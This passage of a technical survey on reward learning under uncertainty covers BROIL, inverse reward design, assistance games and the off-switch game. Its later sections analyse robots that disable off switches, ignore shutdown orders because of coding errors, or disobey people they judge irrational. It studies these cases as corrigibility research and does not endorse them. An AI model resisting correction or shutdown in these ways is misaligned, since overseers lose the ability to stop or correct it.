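- *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) shows that the whole distribution of types can be identifiable, even when types vary continuously, if people's circumstances vary enough.
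- *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) covers the less favourable case in which researchers see only a limited number of choice sets and allow any distribution of tastes. The data then don't determine that distribution.

When the company has a long record for each driver, it can directly separate real differences between drivers from estimation error. Suppose its estimates of how much each driver values the fast road have a standard deviation of 1.0 across drivers, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.6. The real differences then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.0^2 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$. Four times as many trips per driver would halve the standard error and reduce the standard deviation of the estimates to about 0.85. If all drivers shared one reward function, it would instead fall from about 0.6 to about 0.3.

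Some methods don't make this separation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several people's reward ratings for the same action and treats their disagreement as a sign that the objective is ambiguous. But Ben and Carla would disagree about the fast road even if each had a clear objective. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes the opposite problem in automated content moderation, where a standard formula counts all disagreement between agents as uncertainty that better models could remove. It points out that one can't tell from the agents' final judgements alone whether they have different values or lack information.

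### Whose goals count

If the company has one driver whose goals may be like Ben's or like Carla's, it can ask her or watch a few more trips to find out which. If it employs both Ben and Carla, more data will help it estimate how their goals differ, but won't remove the difference.

When each driver can have a separate route, the company can avoid the conflict by inferring a reward function for each driver. But suppose it must choose one route for a van that carries both drivers, and a third road is available. Each driver's value for a road is measured relative to the road that driver likes least.

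| Road | Value to Ben | Value to Carla | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Smooth | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A company that maximises the average would choose the fast or the smooth road, and one that protects whoever is worse off would choose the compromise. If there were three Bens for every Carla, maximising the average would mean choosing the fast road. The company can get the numbers in the table from the logs, but it has to choose between these rules on other grounds.

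The logs don't determine the scale of anyone's rewards, so even to average them, the company has to decide how Carla's units compare with Ben's. If Carla has the same habits but a $\beta$ of 2, the smooth road is worth only 1.1 to her, and the fast road has the highest average.

Governments also have to choose how much weight to give different people's interests. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues, who inferred Danish consumers' preferences about cars and then simulated lowering the tax on new cars while raising the tax on petrol. The change would raise revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. Whether these benefits justify the change depends on how much weight the government gives to the citizens who would not be better off.

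## Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

Even when all the logs come from one courier, the company still has to choose a single policy from a posterior over rewards. Suppose the robot has ten equally likely reward functions drawn from Ana's posterior and can take either her usual route or a shortcut through a courtyard she has never entered. The usual route returns 0.5 under every draw. The shortcut returns 2 under nine draws and −10 under the tenth, in which Ana has some strong reason to avoid the courtyard.

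| Criterion | Shortcut | Known route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward function | 2 | 0.5 | Shortcut |
| Mean over all draws | 0.8 | 0.5 | Shortcut |
| CVaR, worst 50% of draws | −0.4 | 0.5 | Known route |
| CVaR, worst 10% of draws | −10 | 0.5 | Known route |
| Worst case | −10 | 0.5 | Known route |

The first row assumes that the tie between the draws goes to one of the nine. The tenth draw, however bad, then has no effect on the choice made using the most probable reward function, but it does affect the mean. If the shortcut returned −20 under the tenth draw, its mean return would be −0.2, and choosing by the mean would also favour the known route.

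### Planning with the mean reward

A robot that maximises average return doesn't need the whole posterior. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$, its discounted count of visits. The expected return under a reward function $r$ is the sum of $d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\; \mathbb{E}_r[r(s,a)].$$

The right-hand side is the return under the mean reward function, so the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest average return. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that planning this way discards the uncertainty that the learner inferred. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best policy for the mean reward also minimises the average loss relative to the best policy for each reward function, even when the robot must keep some cost within a budget.

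Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same choice. A robot certain that the shortcut returned 0.8 would take it, and so would the robot with ten draws. Uncertainty can change a risk-neutral robot's behaviour only if it can learn more before committing or can leave the decision to someone else.

The mean also depends on the scale of the rewards in each draw, which an optimal courier's logs don't determine. If we double every reward in the tenth draw, the shortcut's mean falls to −0.2 and the known route's rises to 0.55, so the choice switches to the known route.

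### Bad compared with what?

Cautious criteria are also sensitive to constants that have no effect on behaviour. Potential shaping can add the same number to every return under one draw without changing any of Ana's choices. Suppose it adds 13 under the tenth draw, so that the shortcut returns 3 and the known route 13.5. The gap between the two means is still 0.3, but the worst 10% is now 2 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the known route. A robot that maximises CVaR therefore takes the shortcut, even though Ana dislikes it as much as before under the tenth draw.

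Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point. They tried measuring each draw's rewards relative to the starting state, to typical behaviour in the training environment, and to all possible trajectories. Typical training behaviour worked best in their tests, probably because the test environments resembled the training ones. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. If the company uses the known route as its reference, the shortcut scores 1.5 under nine draws and −10.5 under the tenth, with or without the added constant.

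Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) address this ambiguity for worst-case planning in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, an adversary searches a set of reward functions for the one under which the current policy performs worst. Many functions in the set differ only by shaping, and noisy estimates make the search switch among them. Their method keeps only one function from each such group. They report higher returns and faster training than other robust methods, and smaller losses when the rewards change.

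They also prove that this leaves every policy's worst case unchanged, provided shaping doesn't shift the returns. Their example shows why the condition matters. Two actions lead to the same place, each with an unknown reward between 0 and 1, and only the difference between the rewards affects behaviour. In the original set, both actions have a worst case of 0. If the representative always gives the second action a reward of 0, the first action's reward ranges from −1 to 1, and a worst-case planner picks the second action. If the representative makes the two rewards equal in size and opposite in sign, the planner does best by choosing each action half the time.

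### BROIL as a linear program

Pure caution and pure averaging are the two ends of a scale. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, BROIL, that covers everything in between by maximising

$$\lambda \cdot \text{mean} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \mathrm{CVaR},$$

where both terms range over reward functions drawn from the posterior. With CVaR at 10%, the shortcut scores $0.8\lambda - 10(1-\lambda)$. This exceeds 0.5 only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.97, so giving CVaR a weight of just 3% is enough to keep the robot on the known route.

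CVaR looks awkward to optimise because changing the policy also changes which draws are the worst. BROIL gets around this with a standard identity. If $G_i$ is the policy's return under draw $i$ of $N$, and $q$ is the fraction of worst cases, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\, \sigma - G_i)\Big).$$

The best $\sigma$ separates the bad draws from the rest, and the sum measures how far the bad ones fall below it. (Brown and colleagues write $\alpha = 0.95$ where $q$ is 5%.)

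The program chooses the visit counts $d(s,a)$ instead of the policy, since every $G_i$ is a linear function of them. The counts must be consistent with how the environment works:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a'),$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. Each shortfall becomes an extra variable that must be at least 0 and at least $\sigma - G_i$. Everything is then linear, and a standard solver finds the best policy. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the probability of each action. Problems with thousands of states take a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Value at risk (VaR), which reports the return at the edge of the tail instead of the average inside it, has no such shortcut, and optimising it is NP-hard.

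In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement was expensive, while letting a machine age usually cost little but occasionally a great deal. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and CVaR at 1%, the policy for $\lambda = 1$ never replaced anything. The policy for $\lambda = 0$ sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of ageing, and always in the last. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave slightly lower average returns but much better returns in the tail.

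A policy that sometimes replaces parts hedges, and so does one that chooses at random between two shortcuts. Suppose a second shortcut returns −10 under the ninth draw and 2 under the others. Either shortcut alone has a worst-10% return of −10, but tossing a coin between them raises it to −4, because each $G_i$ is an average over the coin toss. A fleet that makes thousands of trips benefits from this diversification, but a robot making a single trip still faces the full −10 if it picks the wrong courtyard.

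The second test used a grid of white and red squares and a single demonstration that kept to the white ones. The demonstration showed that red was worse, but not by how much. The policy for the mean reward cut through the red squares. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red completely. When they used absolute returns, it crossed one red square, because in some of the worst reward functions drawn, white squares also carried large penalties, so finishing quickly mattered most.

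BROIL beat maximum-entropy IRL and an older worst-case method on both average return and CVaR. But Brown and colleagues computed these scores from the posterior that BROIL optimises against and the other methods don't. The scores therefore show that the optimisation works, and give little evidence of how well the policies suit the demonstrator.

The posterior also doesn't determine $\lambda$. Uncertainty can even raise an option's value. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a rule with this effect by assuming that the probability that behaviour is optimal grows exponentially with its reward. Averaging that probability over the uncertainty gives an effective reward of $\tau \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau}]$, which is never below the mean. With $\tau = 1$, the shortcut would be worth 1.89 instead of 0.8.

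### PG-BROIL

The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities, which rules out most robots. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, optimise the same objective by trial and error. Each round of their method, PG-BROIL, has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Compute the average return $v_i$ of those trajectories under every sampled reward function.
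3. Find the best $\sigma$ by trying each $v_i$ in turn.
4. Make actions more likely if they did well under the sampled reward functions, giving reward function $i$, with posterior probability $p_i$, the weight

$$p_i\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{q}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma]\Big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for reward functions in the tail and 0 otherwise. If the robot currently takes the shortcut and only the tenth draw is in the tail, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $q = 10\%$, that draw gets 55% of the weight and each of the others gets 5%. Scoring one trajectory under many reward functions takes computing time but no extra driving.

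Javed and colleagues first gave the learner a known distribution over rewards. A simulated vehicle could cross a grey region where each step was worth 50, 40, 0, −40 or −500, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The average is 5, so a risk-neutral vehicle drives straight through. As $\lambda$ fell, the vehicle went further out of its way to avoid the region. But at $\lambda = 0$, training became unstable, and the resulting policy had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$.

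They then inferred posteriors from people's comparisons of demonstrations, three for a robot that collects rubbish and five for a robot arm that reaches for a target. An uncertain region never lay in the arm's way in the training data, but it sometimes did in the tests.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in forbidden region | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
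| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The arm's problem resembles the shortcut. The target was good under every draw, but the weight on the uncertain region ranged from −1 to 1, with a mean slightly above zero. The arm entered the region when it planned with the mean, but avoided it when it used PG-BROIL. The difference between the two methods in time spent at the target was small compared with the variation between runs.

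In the rubbish task, the mean reward function gave being in the permitted area about as much weight as picking up rubbish, so a robot could get a high reward by staying in that area. Many of the sampled reward functions gave the area a negative weight, so a robot that also had to do well under those samples couldn't rely on staying there. On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7.

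These margins, though impressive, don't show that caution beats averaging in general. No policy can have a higher average return over the posterior than the best policy for the mean reward. If PG-BROIL does better under the true reward, then either caution happened to suit that reward or training failed to find the best policy for the mean. Each task has only one true reward function, so it provides only one such case. Javed and colleagues also report the rubbish and Boxing results for the best value of $\lambda$ they tried, 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The courier company couldn't choose $\lambda$ this way, because it would need Ana's true reward function to score the candidates.

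### How much could a given policy lose?

Sometimes the company already has a policy and wants to know whether it is good enough to use. To answer this, Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample reward functions from the posterior. For each one, they compute the policy's loss, which is the return of the best policy for that reward function minus the return of the company's policy. They then sort the losses and choose one a few places above a high quantile, to allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 independent samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile is the 961st smallest loss. They scale every reward function so that the absolute values of its weights sum to one, which puts the losses in the same units.

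They tested the bound on 200 random grids with 81 squares and eight types of terrain. After one demonstration, the average bound was 0.94, and after nine it was 0.13. The true loss was below the bound in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, which doesn't use a posterior, gave 142.59 after one demonstration and would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. With these weights and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older bound isn't useful with few demonstrations.

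In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. For comparison, they computed a worst-case bound that depends only on how often each policy visits each lane and how often it collides.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
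| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so a driver who keeps to the right uses the lanes very differently, and the worst possible reward function depends only on lanes. The posterior gives such reward functions little weight because they don't explain why the demonstrator kept avoiding cars.

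The tighter bound holds only if the model of the expert is about right. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, settings of $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but with $\beta = 50$ the bound was often below the true loss. The bound is also a form of VaR, so it does not reflect losses beyond the chosen quantile. The shortcut loses nothing under nine of the ten draws and 10.5 under the other, while the known route loses 1.5 under those nine. At the 90% quantile, the shortcut's loss is 0 and the known route's is 1.5, and the shortcut's loss of 10.5 appears only at a higher quantile.

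### Inverse reward design

A reward posterior can also come from a reward function that someone wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that designers choose rewards with particular situations in mind. They therefore treat the written reward, which they call the proxy, as evidence about the intended one:

$$P(\text{proxy} \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{expected return under } r \text{ of the behaviour the proxy produces in training}\big).$$

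A designer is likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In practice, the robot can work out how it would behave there under this proxy reward, treat that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations, and run ordinary IRL.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests this in Lavaland, a grid where a robot must reach a target, preferably over dirt and not grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also has 5% lava, which the designer never thought about. A robot that takes the designer's proxy reward literally may drive through it. Under inverse reward design, every possible reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior over lava's reward is as wide as the prior. A robot that plans for the worst reward sampled from this posterior goes around the lava.

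In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. It still learned to avoid lava when the designer had defined the proxy directly on those numbers. It did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that was trained on the three familiar terrains and could mistake lava for the target.

The planner can look for the worst draw once for the whole trajectory or separately at every step. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar surfaces. One draw values them at 3 and −3, and another at −3 and 3. The whole route is worth 0 under both draws, but taking the minimum at every step gives −6, a value it has under neither draw. The stepwise rule was nevertheless much more reliable in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a small sample seldom contains one draw that is pessimistic about every terrain, whereas the stepwise rule can combine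 low values from different draws.

A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the goal of such planning as choosing actions whose rewards have low variance. Variance is a poor measure of danger because unusually high rewards also increase it. If the shortcut returned 12 under the tenth draw instead of −10, its mean and standard deviation would both be 3. The shortcut would then be better than the known route under every draw, and a robot using CVaR would take it, but a robot that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean would value it at 0 and take the known route.

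### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli take up the case in which the company has no prior knowledge to put into a posterior. They average over a bounded part of the feasible set, using the priors that treat all policies alike. This average, the reward centroid, has a simple formula for each standard model of the expert:

| Assumed expert | Centroid, up to scale and a constant |
|---|---|
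| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for other actions in the states it visits |
| Maximum-causal-entropy | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)$ |

The learner can estimate the centroid by counting how often the expert takes each action, so it needs no sampler and no model of the environment. Planning with the centroid in the original environment provably gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward.

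In a new environment, the centroid is much less helpful. The first formula comes from one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, and the second is the reward function that restates Ana's habits as preferences. Like the first two, the third favours familiar turns wherever they lead. Lazzati and Metelli showed this effect in simulations. When they reversed the arrow keys on a grid, the resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's key presses in the squares the expert had visited.

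The calculation is correct. When there is no reason to favour one explanation of Ana's turn over another, the places she might be heading for average out, leaving only the turn itself. A company that wants its robot to find a sensible detour has to add an assumption, such as the one in AIRL that the reward depends only on the state.

### Worst cases over whole sets

A planner can also guard against every reward function in the feasible set, regardless of its probability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance an application can lose because the data don't identify the reward, and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this approach to decide which of two policies is better, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

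Their paper on centroids lists some difficulties with using this approach for planning. The feasible set is unbounded, so every policy's worst-case loss is infinite until someone limits the rewards, say to between −1 and 1. The limit then affects the answer in ways that are hard to predict. If Ana's logs contain no information about the courtyard, its worst possible reward is the lower limit the company set. Finding the best policy is also computationally hard in general.

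Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, limit the set in a more informative way. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation $\rho$ with a proxy, measured over the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. The worst reward function in this set has an explicit formula. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the new policy's improvement in true reward per step is at least

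$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2},$$

where $m$ is its average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far its visits differ from the reference policy's. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and $m = 1$. If $\chi^2$ is 1.5, the guaranteed improvement is 0.38. If the policy has to stray further to earn the same proxy reward, so that $\chi^2$ is 5, the guarantee turns into a possible loss of 0.4.

The bound applies only to policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits. In other situations, the correlation does not limit the true reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalises departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy.

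### What caution costs

All the cautious methods depend on the tail of the posterior, the part that learners estimate least reliably. If a disastrous reward function has a probability of 1%, a sample of 100 independent draws misses it 37% of the time. In the factory test, CVaR at 1% used only 20 of the 2,000 draws. Approximate posteriors add further errors, and on random grids QVIRL's cautious policies hardly improved the worst cases.

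Small errors in the tail can change decisions. If the learner gives the tenth reward function a probability of 5% instead of 10%, the shortcut's mean rises to 1.4 and its worst-10% return to −4. The robot then takes the shortcut for any $\lambda$ above 0.83, compared with 0.97 under the correct posterior. The mean is less sensitive, but it also depends on whether the bad return is −10 or −20. If Ana has never entered the courtyard, both the probability and the size of that return may come largely from the prior. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, because it protects only against uncertainty that the learner represents.

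Caution also has a downside when the posterior is right. In the shortcut example, taking the known route gives up 0.3 per trip on average. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car so cautious about unlikely events that it never merges onto a busy motorway. A robot that compares every option with its starting position will tend to stay there whenever the rewards are very uncertain, which is sensible in a warehouse but dangerous on a slip road.

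A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would steer around a giant pot of gold just as it steers around lava. They expect the robot's posterior to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

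## Deferring to people and asking for evidence

The company's robot can stop at the courtyard gate and let Ana choose between the shortcut and the usual route, or it can ask her beforehand to show what she would do. Both options are more useful when the robot is less sure what she wants.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that the learner watches while the expert does a task as usual. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game between a person and a robot, also called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it as the person acts. If it infers that the person wants coffee, it brings her a cup instead of collecting coffee for itself.

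The best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior, not the full history. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though still hard.

The person benefits when the robot learns what she values, so she has a reason to teach it, and an expert demonstration may not be the best way to do so. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. She can make two items, and the robot will then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

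Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions and a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL. The robot learned better policies from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. In one example, the expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas. People who know that a robot is learning from them may therefore depart from the Boltzmann model because they want to help.

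### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers used a smaller game to study when a robot should accept correction. A robot considers an action whose value to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

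A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Without her, the robot can get at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, its average is at least as large as both $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The shortcut returns 2 with probability 0.9 and $-10$ with probability 0.1. Taking it has an expected value of 0.8, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Letting an informed Ana decide is worth $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8$. If she can also send the robot along its usual route, which returns 0.5, letting her decide is worth 1.85.

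The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone:

$$\Delta = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big).$$

For the shortcut, $\Delta = \min(1.8,\, 1) = 1$. The incentive is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It is the value of the information in Ana's decision, so it disappears if her decision carries no information. If a faulty switch turned the robot off half the time at random, waiting would be worth only 0.4, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

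### Human error and growing confidence

People make mistakes. If Ana makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the courtyard is good or bad, waiting is worth $1.8 - 2.8e$. This is better than acting alone if she errs less than 36% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational Ana makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With $\beta = 1$, waiting is still worth 1.59, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it is worth 0.72, so the robot should take the shortcut without asking.

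If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, there is a general formula:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, so its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly her decision depends on the action's value. $C$ is the event that she overrides the choice the robot would have made alone. The first term favours deferring when the robot is unsure and the person is well informed, and the second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The toddler can't judge what the car should do as well as the car can, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such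 cases by requiring an agent to respect shutdown requests only in specified circumstances.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot can do better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders.

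So as the robot becomes more confident, it has less incentive to defer, and less human error is enough to remove that incentive. The table repeats the shortcut calculation for smaller probabilities that the courtyard is bad.

| Probability of a bad courtyard | Gain from deferring to a faultless Ana | Error rate above which acting alone is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 4.8% |
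| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

In the last row, a delay penalty of 0.02 is enough to make asking not worthwhile. If the robot's confidence is justified, it is right not to ask, since Ana would almost never need to intervene. But a learner with a wrong model of the expert also grows confident as data accumulate, and it loses its incentive to ask when Ana most needs it to.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, so making it permanently unsure is no solution. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the value of the robot's decisions, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The game also makes the person the only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

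### When the prior excludes the truth

The inequality assumes that the robot's distribution over $U$ is right. If the robot assigns zero probability to reward functions under which the courtyard is bad, it will interpret Ana's order to stop as a mistake, and further orders can't change that.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error has this effect. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases the robot's code has a sign error, so the robot computes $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The person's orders can inform the robot about $\theta$, but the faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value. It therefore loses 50 in the 5% of games where the code is faulty and $\theta = 1$, which makes the average return negative whatever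 the person does. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that order for the same reason.

If the robot's code forces it to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average return of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the places where the shutdown code works, it will. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it expected to get otherwise works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, and fails if avoiding the switch increases its reward even slightly.

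Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible in the cooperative framework but doesn't construct an example.

Designers could fix this game by including the possibility of a sign error in the robot's prior, but they can't list every error in advance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a broader limit. It considers environments in which an agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward, and uses five published criteria for an agent that accepts correction. No single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted sum meet all five criteria in every such environment.

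Milli and colleagues studied a milder error, in which the robot's model leaves out some features the person cares about. The robot then disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than necessary, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. This suggests giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

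They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first few orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action with that order as its only evidence. A maximum-likelihood learner with the right features should nearly always choose the same action, so if the robot often would not, it continues to obey. With ten trial orders, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Carey points out that the check can fail if the code treats two different actions as the same, because the robot can then predict every order perfectly and still carry out the wrong action.

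### Assistance games since 2025

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that ordinary IRL can make a robot impossible to correct even when its prior includes the truth. A person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone working alone on A would put her block at the side, while for B either place would do. If the robot gives A a prior probability of $b$ and sees a perfectly rational person put her block at the side, the probability of A rises only to

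$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$, this is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and again completes B, so she can't get shape A either way.

In their solution, the robot treats her action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B and knew the robot was watching would have put the block at the top, because A never needs a block there, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

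The benefit depends on whether people signal. With $b = 0.2$, the ordinary robot always builds B and is wrong 20% of the time. The new robot is never wrong if people signal, but it is wrong 40% of the time if they place their blocks as if they were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the new robot still gives people more control, because its behaviour responds to what they do. This helps someone who has learned how the robot interprets her actions, but not a newcomer.

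Other recent work tries to make these games practical. Earlier experiments had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds and have to learn each other's habits. The person's preference may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only her action and the resulting reward.

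They give the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for this problem. Over $T$ rounds, the pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round shrinks, but cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the two share a random string at the start. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general, though particular games may be much easier.

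### Choosing the next demonstration

The robot can ask Ana for a demonstration instead of waiting for her to intervene. Her time is limited, so it should request demonstrations where they will help most.

One measure is the expected information gain about the reward. For a single action $A$, this is

$$H(A) - \mathbb{E}_r[H(A \mid r)],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable Ana's action is to the robot, and the second how unpredictable it would remain if the robot knew her reward function. At the fork in the park, before any trips, both ways are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.68 bits, because a Boltzmann-rational courier sometimes errs. Watching her choose is therefore worth 0.32 bits.

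*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) calls this criterion Reward-EIG and extends it to whole trajectories. The paper also shows why the second term matters. Kweon and colleagues (2023) had proposed querying the expert where their actions are most unpredictable. But at a roundabout with four equally good exits, Ana's choice has 2 bits of entropy and reveals nothing about her reward. In a test grid with a "jail" cell where all actions were equivalent, every query this method made was about the jail, and the answers provided no useful information.

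Information about the reward can also be useless for choosing a policy. If the robot already knows that Ana prefers the canal path, it doesn't need to know by how much. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose questions by how much the robot's current policy might lose. Their method, ActiveVaR, repeats these steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for the most probable one.
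2. For each possible starting state, compute a high quantile of that policy's loss, such as the 95% quantile, as in Brown and Niekum's bound.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the state where this quantile is highest, and update the posterior.
4. Stop when the highest quantile falls below a chosen limit.

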